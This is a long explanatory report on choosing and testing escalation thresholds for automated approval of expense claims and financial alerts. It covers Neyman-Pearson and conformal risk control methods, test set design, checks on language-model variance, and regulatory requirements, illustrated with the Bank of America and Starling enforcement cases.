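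The comparison has to use the same cases and the same labels. Yu and colleagues prove that sending a set of cases to reviewers raises accuracy only if the reviewers are right more often than the model *on that set*. On their river data, the break-even accuracy was about 93%. A reviewer who is right about 98% of ordinary claims may be right much less often on the difficult ones a system escalates.

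An automated system can also be riskier than human reviewers with the same miss rate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju note that an agent that fails to escalate when it is wrong will spread its errors at scale. Ten reviewers have partly different blind spots, but a single system has the same ones on every claim, so an employee who discovers that it never questions a certain kind of receipt can submit one every week.

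Suppose the old process and the new one each average 12 misses a year. If the misses are independent, the chance of more than 24 in a year is below one in a thousand. If one flaw instead affects a whole group of claims, so that misses come in batches of 12, and batches occur independently about once a year, the chance is 8%. The expected loss is the same either way, as long as each miss costs the same. But 36 wrongful payments to one fraudulent supplier could do more damage than 36 scattered mistakes. A company worried about this should set its limit below the human miss rate, or cap how much the system may approve for any one supplier.

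Reviewers' errors are also correlated, since colleagues share training and habits. Software has the advantage that engineers can correct a flaw once for all future claims, whereas a manager has to retrain reviewers one by one. But somebody has to notice the flaw first, and nobody reads the claims the system approves unless the company arranges for it.

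## Setting the threshold and running the release test

Suppose the expense company has chosen a limit of 1% on its miss rate. It now has to turn that limit into a threshold and find out whether the finished system stays within it. The order of the steps matters:

1. Write down which claims need review, and set the risk limit for each severity class.
2. Add the fixed rules that always escalate.
3. Choose the threshold on labelled claims kept for that purpose, called calibration data.
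4. Freeze the whole system, including the model, prompt, rules and threshold.
5. Test it once, on labelled claims that nobody has used to build or adjust it.
6. Run it beside the human reviewers without letting it approve anything.
7. Release it for limited amounts or categories.

Lonkar likewise requires organisations to choose the threshold on one set of cases and evaluate it once on another. Nobody may relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

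The fixed rules take priority over the score. *AI-Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation in the Compliance Technology Field* (Zhong, 2026) describes compliance software in which a match with a legal rule likewise overrides the model. The company should add its rules before choosing the threshold because they change which claims the score has to catch. If rules reliably catch 80 of the 200 claims that need review each month, the score has to find only the other 120. An overall miss rate of 1% allows two missed claims a month, which is 1.7% of those 120. In the bell-curve model, this reduces needless reviews from 2,450 a month to about 1,880 if the remaining claims have the same spread of scores, although the rules will add some needless reviews of their own.

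### Two methods with a guarantee

A threshold that meets the error limit on a sample of labelled claims often fails to meet it on new ones. For example, a team might take 300 claims that need review and lower the threshold until the system misses no more than 1% of them, or three, but the true miss rate could still be above 1%. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) reports 1,000 simulations of this approach, using two overlapping bell curves and a limit of 5%. Only about half of the thresholds kept the true error rate within the limit. Cross-validation, which measures the error on five parts of the data in turn and averages the results, did no better.

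Their alternative, the Neyman-Pearson order-statistic method, adds a safety margin. In the terms used for approvals, it works like this:

- Set aside *n* claims that need review and that engineers did not use to train the model.
- Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
- Choose the limit α on the miss rate, and a small probability δ of exceeding it that the company can accept.
- Find the largest number of misses, *k*, that the formula below allows. Put the threshold at the (*k* + 1)th lowest score and escalate every claim at or above it.

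The probability that the true miss rate exceeds α is at most

*v*(*k*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) α^*j* (1 − α)^(*n* − *j*), summed over *j* = 0, 1, …, *k*,

and *k* has to be small enough that *v*(*k*) ≤ δ. To see where this comes from, imagine the score below which exactly a share α of all claims needing review fall. The threshold is too high only if it lies above that score, and this happens only if *k* or fewer of the calibration claims fell below it. Each of them had a probability α of doing so, which gives the binomial sum.

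With 300 claims, α = 1% and δ = 5%, allowing no misses gives *v*(0) = 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%, which is within δ, but allowing one gives 19.8%. The threshold therefore goes at the lowest of the 300 scores. The method needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) claims, the same minimum as for a zero-miss test, so with fewer than 299 it can't set a threshold for these values of α and δ.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a weaker guarantee that needs fewer claims. Their method works for any bounded loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. It picks the least cautious setting for which

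*n* / (*n* + 1) × (average loss on the calibration data) + *B* / (*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where *B* is the largest loss a single case can cause. If a miss counts as 1 and anything else as 0, this simplifies to

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next claim as a miss. The rule works because the next claim needing review is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking, so it scores below the threshold with probability (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1). With 300 claims and a limit of 1%, the company may allow two misses and set the threshold at the third-lowest score.

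| Method, with 300 calibration claims | Misses allowed | Average true miss rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% | Typical needless reviews a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate of at most 1% | 3 | 1.33% | 65% | 2,220 |
| Conformal risk control | 2 | 1.00% | 42% | 2,590 |
| Neyman-Pearson, δ = 5% | 0 | 0.33% | 4.9% | 4,250 |

The miss rates and probabilities hold for any score without ties, but the workload figures depend on the assumed bell curves. If a hundred companies used conformal risk control, their average miss rate would be within the limit, but about 42 would exceed it. With the Neyman-Pearson method, about five would exceed it.

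Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on images of gut polyps, where a false negative is a part of the polyp that the software fails to mark. They set a limit of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the false-negative rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average met the limit, but with that much spread, many individual splits must have exceeded it.

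The Neyman-Pearson guarantee suits a release gate better because a company that releases one system and keeps it for a year should care more about its own miss rate than about the average over hypothetical companies. It requires about 1,660 more reviews a month in this example. Increasing the number of labelled claims to 1,049 would let the company allow five misses under the same guarantee and would reduce typical needless reviews to about 3,200. Conformal risk control is useful when labelled claims are scarce, since it needs only 99 for a 1% limit.

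Neither method can certify a miss rate of zero. In conformal risk control, (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) is positive even when *k* is 0, so no threshold qualifies at α = 0, and the procedure falls back on its most cautious setting and escalates everything. In the Neyman-Pearson method, *v*(0) is 1 for any number of claims when α = 0, so no amount of calibration data is enough.

Both guarantees also assume that future claims resemble the calibration claims. Conformal risk control in its original form is unsuitable for limiting the error rate among approvals, because lowering the threshold can increase that rate. If a system approves 1,000 claims and two are wrong, the rate is 0.2%. If a lower threshold then sends 600 harmless claims to reviewers and the two wrong approvals remain, the rate rises to 0.5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their guarantee can fail badly for losses that can increase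 as the threshold falls. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the approach to cover them.

A company with several severity classes can use *HNPclassifier* (2026), an R package that applies the Neyman-Pearson method to the classes in order of importance. Each type of error that places a case in too mild a class has its own limit and δ.

### Tests on fraud data

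Calibrating on all cases together can hide misses among the rare cases that matter, just as overall accuracy does. *Temporal Graph Prototype-conditioned Conformal Prediction for Fraud Detection* (2026) found this problem on four fraud datasets. The methods it tested give each transaction a set of labels ("fraud", "legitimate" or both) that should contain the correct label with a stated probability. With most existing methods, the set contained the correct label too rarely for fraud and more often than necessary for legitimate transactions.

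The paper's method included the right label in its set for 96% of frauds. If a company approved only transactions labelled solely "legitimate", it would approve at most 4% of the frauds. The sets contained an average of 1.26 labels, compared with 1.53 for the best competing method that calibrated each class separately, so a person would have fewer cases to settle.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) limits the error rate among approvals instead of the miss rate. The procedure calculates an upper bound on that error rate for each of up to 40 thresholds, then picks the threshold that approves the most cases while keeping the bound within the limit. Deng tested it on three public datasets, with simulated audits to supply the labels.

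| Data | Limit on errors among approvals | Cases automated | Actual error rate among approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 2% | 84.4% | 1.38% |
| Card transactions (ULB) | 0.1% | 67.4% | 0.013% |
| Bitcoin transactions (Elliptic++) | 2% | 81.3%, including some automatic blocks | 1.93% |

All three results were within their limits on average, but the first looks much worse as a miss rate. The test period contained 334,125 online payments, of which 12,249 were fraudulent. Approving 84.4% of the payments with a 1.4% error rate means approving roughly 3,900 frauds, about a third of the total. Only 3.7% of all the payments were fraudulent, so a 2% limit wasn't strict. The miss rate for the card transactions was about 6%.

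When Deng applied the 0.1% limit to all three datasets, automation fell to zero for the online payments and 3.4% for the bitcoin transactions. Automation also depended on the quality of the scores. Replacing the main model with a simpler one, under the same rules and the original limits, reduced automation to 35.6%, 52.7% and 36.4%. A finite-sample guarantee holds even with a poor model, but the company has to review more cases.

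DISCO, a method for credit card fraud that Zhu, Zhang and colleagues published in 2026, sets its limit on the false-negative rate itself. According to Deng, it combines conformal control of that rate with deep metric learning, in which a neural network learns to place similar transactions close together and dissimilar ones far apart. The metric learning tries to separate fraud from honest payments, and the conformal control sets the threshold. DISCO also recalibrates on a rolling window of recent data. This helps when fraud changes, but the threshold in use in June won't be the one the company tested in January, so the release test has to cover the recalibration procedure as well as one threshold. Deng adds that DISCO's measure of operational efficiency leaves out the work of auditing approved transactions.

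Engineers can also account for the limit during training, instead of adding a threshold afterwards. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) did this for tumour images and reduced false positives by 23–42% on average while controlling the false-negative rate. It is not known whether expense claims or payments would show a similar gain.

### What to put in the test

A test set has to reveal specific weaknesses and measure how often the system will fail in ordinary use, but the best cases for one purpose are often poor for the other.

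| Part of the test set | Purpose | Can it be used to estimate the miss rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Past misses | Check that old faults have not returned | No |
| Deliberately altered documents | Find out what the system can be tricked into approving | No |
| Extra cases from rare categories | Measure failures that a random sample would barely include | Yes, after reweighting |
| Randomly chosen ordinary claims | Estimate the miss rate and automation rate | Yes |

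De Jesus adds past failures to the test set for the financial AI agents described earlier. In one example, monitoring software catches a draft that calls a fund "a safe bet". A reviewer must record what the draft should have said before the case can become a test item, which keeps the system's mistake out of the answer key.

Altered documents could include an invoice with a changed bank account or a receipt with a fainter "X". Lonkar also suggests blur, skew, stamps and foreign number formats, but warns that artificial damage can't replace documents that are naturally hard to read. The set should also include harmless versions, or a system could pass by escalating everything that looks odd. Three of the ten briefs in De Jesus's adversarial test are compliant for this reason.

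Rare categories need extra test cases because a random sample contains too few of their claims. Suppose 120 of the 2,400 claims that need review each year are foreign invoices. A random sample of 300 of these claims would include about 15 foreign invoices, and if the system missed none of them, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for that category would still be 18%. With 100 foreign invoices and no misses, the bound would be 3%.

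The company could therefore test 100 foreign invoices and 200 other claims. If the system misses 20 of the former and one of the latter, the raw miss rate is 21 out of 300, or 7%. But each foreign invoice in the test stands for 1.2 of last year's claims, while each of the others stands for 11.4. The estimate for the year is

20 × 1.2 + 1 × 11.4 = 35.4 misses out of 2,400, or 1.5%.

If the company left out the weights, it would think the system was nearly five times worse than it is. The extra invoices are still useful because without them the company might not notice that the system misses one foreign invoice in five.

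Over-sampling makes the overall result less precise. If the system missed nothing in either group, a simple way of combining the two bounds gives an overall limit of 1.9%, compared with 1.0% for 300 claims chosen at random. Over-sampling also affects calibration. If the threshold is chosen on a sample that is one-third foreign invoices, its guarantee applies to that mix of claims, not to the company's own.

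A test can be too easy if it contains near-duplicates of the calibration data, such as invoices from the same supplier. Lonkar recommends keeping each supplier, customer or template in only one of the two datasets where practical, and reporting results separately for familiar templates, new templates and a later period.

### When the system uses a language model

Both threshold methods need only a ranking of claims, so a language model's confidence scores can be useful even if it is right far less than 80% of the time when it gives a score of 80%, as long as it gives riskier claims lower scores. The scores are less useful when the model gives nearly every claim the same one, as Ramp found.

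The expected-loss rule, by contrast, needs accurate probabilities. Lonkar wants evaluators to check confidence at the level where the system makes its decision. A model may be 99% sure of each of five amounts on an invoice, but if its errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is about 95%. A missing confidence figure should count as unavailable, and for an approval system the safe response is to escalate.

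A language model may also give different answers to the same claim on different runs. Suppose the test contains five claims that should be escalated but that the system escalates only 90% of the time, and the system always handles the other claims correctly. It then has a 59% chance of completing one run without errors, but only about a 0.5% chance of completing ten. The company should run each test claim several times and record how often the decision changes.

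Running 300 claims ten times doesn't provide as much evidence as running 3,000 different claims. A single run per claim can still support a bound on the average miss rate, as long as the company also decides each live claim only once. If employees can resubmit escalated claims, a claim that the system wrongly approves 10% of the time has a 41% chance of being approved within five attempts.

One remedy is to run the model three times on every live claim and escalate the claim if any run returns "escalate". If the runs were independent, the chance of wrongly approving that claim would fall from 10% to 0.1%. But a harmless claim that the system escalates 5% of the time would then reach a reviewer 14% of the time. Repeated runs also wouldn't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

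Small tests make random variation look like progress. De Jesus reports that a new prompt raised the accuracy of the language model Claude Sonnet from 90% to 100% on a sample of ten questions, a difference of one question. The same model failed the gate on the full set of 150 questions. De Jesus uses the small sample for demonstrations and counts only full runs as evidence for reviewers.

Any change to the prompt or model can shift the scores, so the old threshold loses its guarantee. In De Jesus's pipeline, moving a new prompt into production can trigger the gate automatically, and a failure blocks the release until someone reviews it. The pipeline was built to be faster than the bank's manual process, which took weeks and was designed for credit models that changed twice a year. Lonkar would also require requalification after a change to the image processing, the data format, a validation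 rule or the threshold.

Some systems change their own threshold. Zhong describes a controller at a British bank that adjusts the threshold and processing capacity in response to error rates and backlogs. In one example, given without data, it moves the threshold from 0.88 to 0.84. This design is risky for approvals. If such a controller can raise the threshold when the queue gets long, the system will approve more claims when reviewers are busiest, under settings that nobody tested.

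### Fixing failures and testing again

A company that does everything properly may still fail its own release test. Suppose it sets the threshold at the lowest of 300 calibration scores, as the Neyman-Pearson method recommends, then tests the system on 299 new claims and allows no misses. The system passes only if the lowest of all 599 scores is among the first 300, which has a 50% chance however good the model is. With the conformal threshold, the chance of passing is about 12%. Testing on 1,049 claims and allowing five misses would raise the chance for the Neyman-Pearson threshold to 78%.

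Rerunning the same test after engineers have seen and corrected its failures doesn't show how well the system will handle new claims. Suppose a system misses 2% of claims that need review, including six of the 300 in the test. Engineers add instructions to handle those six, and the system passes the second run. If the instructions help with no other claims, the system still misses about 2% of new claims that need review, and its chance of passing a fresh test of the same size would be 0.2%.

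Real corrections usually help with some similar claims too. But even if these had halved the miss rate to 1%, the chance of passing a fresh test would be only 4.9%. The rerun would be clean in both situations. It does show that the six known faults are gone, which is worth checking before every release.

Trying several versions weakens the evidence even if nobody studies the failures. If a company tries 20 systems that each miss 1% of claims, and gives each a fresh test of 300 claims, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. Lonkar therefore advises against choosing the best system on a test set and then reporting its result as though the company had picked it beforehand. The company should keep a final test set sealed until it has chosen a system.

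The company therefore needs a regression set, which it can reuse and expand with every known miss, and a sealed set, which it uses once. After a failure, it can add the sealed claims to the regression set, but it needs new sealed claims to test the corrected system. With 2,400 claims needing review each year, the company could fill about eight sets of 299, including one for calibration. If it expects to make up to five attempts, it should run each test at 99% confidence, which requires 459 claims, so that the total chance of passing a system that misses 1% stays below 5%.

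### Pass rules for critical errors

Lonkar calls a pass rule non-compensatory when a good result in one area cannot make up for a bad one in another. The system passes only if its overall score is high enough and, for every type of critical error *g*,

*U*₍g₎ ≤ η₍g₎,

where *U*₍g₎ is the upper confidence bound on that error and η₍g₎ is its limit. Using the bound means that a category with no errors can still fail if it contained too few cases.

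De Jesus's pipeline applies rules of this kind to whole AI agents. It was published by Langfuse, a vendor whose testing software it uses. One agent that analyses annual reports must score at least 85% on accuracy, 80% on whether the evidence supports its answers, 90% on using the right tools and 100% on compliance, all in the same run. An agent that guesses a financial ratio correctly without using the calculator loses marks for tool use. In a ten-question run, the model Claude Haiku scored 97% on supported answers but only 60% on numerical accuracy. The average of the two, 78.5%, would hide that four in ten numbers were wrong.

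Meeting the 100% compliance requirement means only that the checker found none of the prohibited phrases on its list. The gate function printed in the article also averages only the scores that exist. If 30 of 150 cases crashed and received no score, the other 120 would determine the result unless something else counted the failures. For an approval system, every missing or malformed answer should count as an escalation if the software escalates it in use, and as a miss otherwise. Although the project's files use the word "certification", De Jesus stresses that the pipeline issues no certificate and that approval stays with people.

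IDC, an analyst firm, recommends a similar approach in *Six Conditions Determine When AI Earns Autonomy in Any Business Function* (2026) but gives no test results. The six conditions include adequate accuracy, a complete audit trail and no serious corrections by reviewers, and all six must hold at once. For contract review, IDC wants "zero missed material obligations" and a low rate of changes by lawyers before people reduce their oversight. For finance work, including expense approval, it wants a low exception rate with no material errors over a defined period.

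Both criteria prevent a good average from offsetting a serious miss, but neither sets a minimum number of serious cases for the test. A system that found all of 30 material obligations would meet the contract criterion, even though the upper bound on its miss rate is 9.5%. IDC also gives a sample notice to managers in which software has handled 1,240 invoice exceptions and staff have changed 15, all of low value. If only 25 of the 1,240 were serious, the record is consistent with the software missing 11% of serious cases. The record also counts any error that staff failed to notice as agreement.

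### From the test to a limited release

After a clean test, the company can run the system in shadow mode, where the system makes a decision on every live claim but reviewers still determine the outcome. This can expose problems that a prepared test set doesn't contain, such as a missing data field or an import tool that skips the fixed rules. It also shows the automation rate on an ordinary month's claims, though it doesn't save reviewers any time while it runs.

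Reviewers should decide without seeing the system's answer. Even then, if they overlook ten of the month's 200 claims that need review, the comparison won't reveal any of those ten that the system would also have approved. A second person should therefore read a random sample of the claims that both approved. A month without a miss still leaves an upper bound of 1.5% on the miss rate, so shadow mode is more a check on the earlier test than a replacement for it.

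If the shadow run reveals a fault, the corrected system has to go back to calibration and a new sealed test. If not, Lonkar recommends first using the system to assist reviewers, then automating a few low-risk categories, and only later a wider range. The company should be able to return immediately to the last approved version and to stop automatic approvals altogether. IDC suggests making each expansion a trial of fixed length, such as 30 or 90 days.

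A cap on the claim amount limits the loss from each miss. If the company automates only claims up to $200, and 1,200 of the year's claims needing review fall within that cap, a miss rate of 1% means 12 wrongful approvals and a loss of at most $2,400 in payments. But the test has to include enough claims within the cap. If only 60 of the 299 clean test claims were for $200 or less, the result is compatible with up to 58 wrongful approvals a year. The company should test more small claims before releasing the system, even though it has already passed.

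The cap also gives employees a new figure to stay under. The company should add up related claims before applying the cap. It should also review a sample of the claims just below the cap, as banks do with their alert thresholds.

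## What financial rules and supervisors require

None of the main American, British, European or Singaporean rules on screening payments, monitoring for money laundering or using AI in finance sets a maximum miss rate for software, at zero or any other level. Sanctions law comes closest, because the authorities can penalise a company for a single prohibited payment however good its software was. Money-laundering rules require a bank only to run a reasonable programme for finding suspicious activity. The expense company must obey sanctions law like any other business, but it isn't a bank and has no duty to monitor customers for money laundering.

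### Liability for one payment

OFAC can impose civil penalties "based on strict liability", which means it can penalise a company that did not know, and had no reason to know, that it was dealing with a sanctioned party. Britain adopted a similar rule for civil penalties in June 2022. Every sanctions match that an automated approval system misses is therefore a possible violation, and the company can still be liable even if the system missed none in its release test.

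The test may still affect the size of the penalty. Under its enforcement guidelines, OFAC considers whether the company was reckless, what its managers knew and how good its compliance programme was. OFAC doesn't tell companies which software to use or where to set a matching threshold.

A bank would struggle to show in advance that it will meet a standard of no prohibited payments. Suppose it screens 100 million payments a year and one in 2.5 million is a true match, the median rate that large US banks reported. That is 40 true matches a year. With a miss rate of 1%, the bank would let a prohibited payment through about once every two and a half years, but it would need more than seven years to collect enough true matches for a 299-case test. In practice, it has to test with invented payments that use listed names.

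Screening tests can also fail to cover the part of the system that fails. In October 2026, Bank of America agreed to pay OFAC $11,662,930 for 475 apparent violations. According to Mr. Sanctions' *October 13, 2026* (2026), a post on a sanctions blog, the transactions were worth about $14.8 million and the violations had four causes. One began in May 2021, when the bank automated the routing of cross-border payments with software that picked intermediary banks from a vendor's directory. In March 2022, after the United States imposed sanctions over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the bank learned that the directory included banks OFAC had blocked. A test of customer-name matching would not have covered that directory.

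*What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026) describes another weakness at the same bank. Once an analyst had cleared an alert as a false positive, the system automatically released later payments that matched the same criteria. Some false hit lists work the same way. If the payee receives a payment every week, one wrong clearance releases 52 payments a year without review.

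### A duty to run a reasonable programme

The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) enforces the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), issued against Bank of America, states that the law requires a bank to have policies and controls, independent testing, a responsible officer, training and "risk-based procedures" for checking customers and monitoring their transactions. The OCC's rule similarly requires a programme "reasonably designed to assure and monitor" compliance.

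The "reasonably designed" standard leaves room for errors. In a 2020 law, Congress also said that banks should direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers and activities "rather than toward lower-risk customers and activities". A bank that escalated every transaction to avoid all misses would go against this priority by spending resources on reviewing low-risk transactions.

The duty to report suspicious activity is stricter, since it applies to individual transactions. A bank generally has 30 days to report after detecting the relevant facts. "Reason to suspect" is an objective standard, so a bank can't necessarily excuse a missing report because nobody opened the file. This matters when a second program closes alerts without human review, because the monitoring software has already recorded the activity as unusual.

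Even so, the FFIEC tells examiners to judge a bank's decision-making process rather than individual decisions. If the bank has a process, followed it and decided not to report, examiners should not criticise it for failing to report "unless the failure is significant or accompanied by evidence of bad faith". This is probably the clearest official statement that one false negative is not a programme failure. However, it protects considered decisions, and it is less clear whether software that closes an alert in a fraction of a second has made one.

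To impose its main civil penalty, FinCEN must show that a bank acted willfully, which includes reckless disregard and willful blindness. A bank's own tests can therefore count against it. If they show that a threshold lets suspicious activity through, managers who don't change it can no longer say they were unaware.

The details of these programme rules may change. The accounting firm BDO reports that FinCEN proposed a fundamental reform of them in April 2026, replacing a 2024 proposal.

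The OCC has already criticised a system that closes alerts automatically. Willkie (2026), a law firm, describes an order against a bank whose payment business had grown faster than its controls. The bank's automated triage "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts", including some that it should have escalated, and the bank's independent testing was weak. Without these failures, a high closure rate would be unremarkable, because most alerts are false.

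### Testing on both sides of the line

Banks check whether a monitoring threshold is in the right place by comparing cases on either side of it, which they call above-the-line and below-the-line testing. Above the line, they check how many alerts turned out to be worth reporting. Below it, they sample activity that raised no alert and have analysts investigate it as if it had.

Suppose a bank raises an alert when a customer receives more than $20,000 from abroad within 30 days. In one quarter, 1,200 customers exceed that amount, and analysts investigate all of them. The bank then samples 100 customers from each of the two bands just below the threshold.

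| Received from abroad in 30 days | Customers | Investigated | Worth reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $20,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 96 (8%) |
| $17,500 to $20,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 9 (9%) |
| $15,000 to $17,500 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 (1%) |
| Under $15,000 | 40,000 | 0 | Unknown |

Customers in the band just below the current threshold are about as likely to warrant a report as those above it, so the threshold is hard to defend. Lowering it to $17,500 would add 1,000 investigations a quarter and produce about 90 more reports. Lowering it further to $15,000 would add another 1,000 investigations but only about ten more reports. The same reasoning can justify raising a threshold if the alerts just above it almost never lead to a report.

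If the analysts had found no reportable customers in either sample, the 200 clean cases would give a 95% upper bound of 1.5%, or about 30 reportable customers among the 2,000 in the two bands. The bank found 96 above the line, so it could still be missing 30 of 126, or 24%, of the reportable customers who received more than $15,000.

The clean sample also gives no information about the 40,000 customers below $15,000. If one in 1,000 of them deserved a report, that would add 40 customers, more than the bound allows for both sampled bands together. The test also leaves out suspicious patterns that the rule doesn't measure, such as a customer who receives small sums through ten different accounts.

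Finally, the analysts can miss reportable customers. If they miss one in five, the bound for the sampled bands rises from 30 customers to about 37. Analysts who know that a case comes from below the line may also expect to find nothing. A bank can reduce this problem by mixing the sampled cases into the ordinary queue without marking them.

### Testing duties in New York and Washington

New York turned much of this practice into law. Part 504 of its financial regulator's rules, in force since January 2017, applies to state-licensed banks, money transmitters and cheque cashers. Their monitoring programmes must be "reasonably designed" and based on a risk assessment. The institutions must document the assumptions behind their thresholds and keep checking that they remain relevant.

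Part 504 also requires "end-to-end, pre- and post-implementation testing". The testing must cover, where relevant, the system's input data, detection logic and output. For sanctions filters, it must also cover whether the list and threshold settings suit the institution's risks. The board or a senior officer must certify compliance every year. Part 504 sets no pass mark for the tests, so an institution could choose a false-negative limit of 1%, 0.1% or zero, but it would have to justify the choice.

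The regulator's first draft would have forbidden institutions from changing their programme because they lacked the staff to review its alerts. The final version dropped that ban and instead requires them to document any material weakness and how they plan to fix it.

The best-known federal guidance on testing models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced both SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same text, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the OCC's earlier guidance.

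The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers complex quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory, and excludes simple deterministic rules. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a statistical risk score, but not a fixed $50 limit or a language model that reads a case and approves it. For tools outside its scope, the guidance leaves each bank to work out suitable controls through its general risk management.

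A bank should normally validate a covered model before first use. If an urgent business need prevents this, the bank should take precautions such as limiting the model's use. The guidance also describes "outcomes analysis", in which the bank compares the model's output with actual outcomes and considers recalibrating the model if errors exceed the bank's own performance thresholds. Experts with enough independence and standing to force changes should challenge the model. The same principles apply to models bought from vendors, even when the vendor won't disclose the code.

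The model risk guidance is not binding. The Federal Reserve states that it will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although it may act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance also states that "material model risk can remain" after sound development and rigorous validation, which is difficult to reconcile with a demand for zero false negatives.

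An order against a particular bank can be much more demanding. OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) against Bank of America requires a documented method for setting and adjusting thresholds, regular testing, and independent validation of the data, models and rules. The bank must tell its board about every instance in which a defect in the data, models or rules kept potentially suspicious activity from further review. It must also find the areas that its automated monitoring doesn't cover and monitor them manually. The order also calls for "well-supported risk tolerances", so even a regulator that had found serious failures asked for a justified limit instead of zero.

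### Singapore and the European Union

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) takes a similar approach to AI. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines for financial institutions, which cover generative AI and AI agents, unlike the US guidance. An institution would keep an inventory of its AI systems and rate each use by its possible impact, complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. It would apply stricter testing, human oversight and monitoring to the riskier uses. A model that closes alerts without a person would presumably score high on reliance, but the proposal contains no maximum error rate.

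Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents, published by its Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, applies beyond finance. It recommends limiting in advance what an agent can do and choosing checkpoints where a person must approve an action, especially one that is hard to reverse. In an expense system, a payment to a new bank account would be an obvious checkpoint. The framework also warns that people may trust an agent too readily, so organisations should check whether their oversight works.

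The European Union's AI Act treats software that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, unless it is used to detect fraud. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee such a system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The EU has postponed the start of this duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

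Human oversight in this sense doesn't require a person to read every loan application before the lender approves it. EU lawmakers wrote a separate rule where they wanted people to confirm individual results. For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric features, the same article generally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it. Credit scoring has no equivalent rule. The Act also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and has the provider declare it. A lender can question the declared figure, but the Act doesn't set one that the system must meet.

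### Starling's partial list

In October 2024 the FCA announced a fine of £28,959,426 against Starling Bank, a British app-based bank. Starling had grown from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023, and its controls had not kept pace. In January 2023 the bank discovered that since 2017 its automated screening had checked customers against only a fraction of the names on the full sanctions list.

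Starling was fined for failings in its screening system, not for one missed customer, although it later reported several possible sanctions breaches to the authorities. The bank had not formally tested how the screening was calibrated, so it had no sound basis for its matching threshold. Many of the names it needed to find were also missing from the data. Lowering the threshold would not have fixed this, because the software can't match a customer to a name it doesn't have.

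This system could also have passed a release test, finding every name, if the engineers had taken the test names from the list inside the software. Names drawn from the official list would have exposed the fault quickly, since even a system that held 90% of that list would have had only a 0.5% chance of finding all 50 names in a random sample.

The FCA also fined Starling for opening more than 54,000 accounts for high-risk customers after the bank had agreed not to open any while it improved its controls. That failure was unrelated to screening accuracy, so the fine can't be used to estimate the penalty for a missed sanctions match.

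### Bank of America's 20-point threshold

On 13 October 2026, FinCEN imposed a $1.2 billion penalty on Bank of America for violations from 2018 to 2025. The OCC's $750 million penalty counts toward that amount, while the OFAC settlement is separate. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Announces Record Enforcement Actions Against Bank of America* puts the total at more than $1.21 billion. The bank admitted willful violations to FinCEN, whereas in the 2024 order it had neither admitted nor denied the OCC's findings.

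Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), an article on a legal directory's site, describes the monitoring system, Event Processor. The system assigned points to each alert, grouped alerts by customer and opened a case only when a group reached 20 points within 13 months, so investigators generally did not receive individual alerts. The threshold was "initially set by stakeholder judgment" and stayed in place until December 2023. Some high-risk factors earned only one point, so a customer could trigger one of them 19 times without the system opening a case.

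The bank did test below the line, and between 38% and 45% of the groups that scored just under 20 points warranted a suspicious activity report. In the study of large US banks described earlier, there were about four reports for every 100 alerts. The comparison is rough because Event Processor combined several alerts into one group, but the cases this bank left uninvestigated were apparently far more likely to warrant a report than the alerts a typical bank investigates. Even a small sample would probably have revealed the problem, since at 38%, ten randomly chosen groups would have had less than a 1% chance of containing nothing to report.

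Managers responded badly to the evidence. In 2021 the bank recalibrated the system, reducing the risk weights overall, and described the change in terms of "case load reduction" and a "permissible" loss of reports. In 2023 the head of financial crimes directed a senior manager to repeat a test that had exposed gaps, and the conclusion of the second test was that the system was "working as intended". When the bank finally lowered the threshold and reviewed earlier activity, it found nearly 8,900 missed reports covering almost $4 billion.

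Crowley and Priamursky report a related OCC finding that the system never escalated between 18% and 44% of the suspicious activity it captured from 2019 to 2023. This is close to a miss rate for the scoring step alone, because it leaves out a good deal of activity that the system never captured. For example, Event Processor gave only limited coverage of deposited money orders, a gap that a better threshold on the existing score could not have fixed. Two online car auction businesses received more than 680,000 money orders, often in sequence and just under the $3,000 at which identification rules apply.

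Staffing seems to explain why the threshold lasted so long. The bank expected a lower threshold to double its investigations and require about 750 more people. ua.news' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* puts the increase at roughly 16,000 investigations a month, or about one per new employee per working day. If each employee cost $100,000 a year, the bank avoided paying $75 million a year, which fits FinCEN's view that it probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars. The queue was already too long in 2024, when 200,000 alerts had no assigned investigator.

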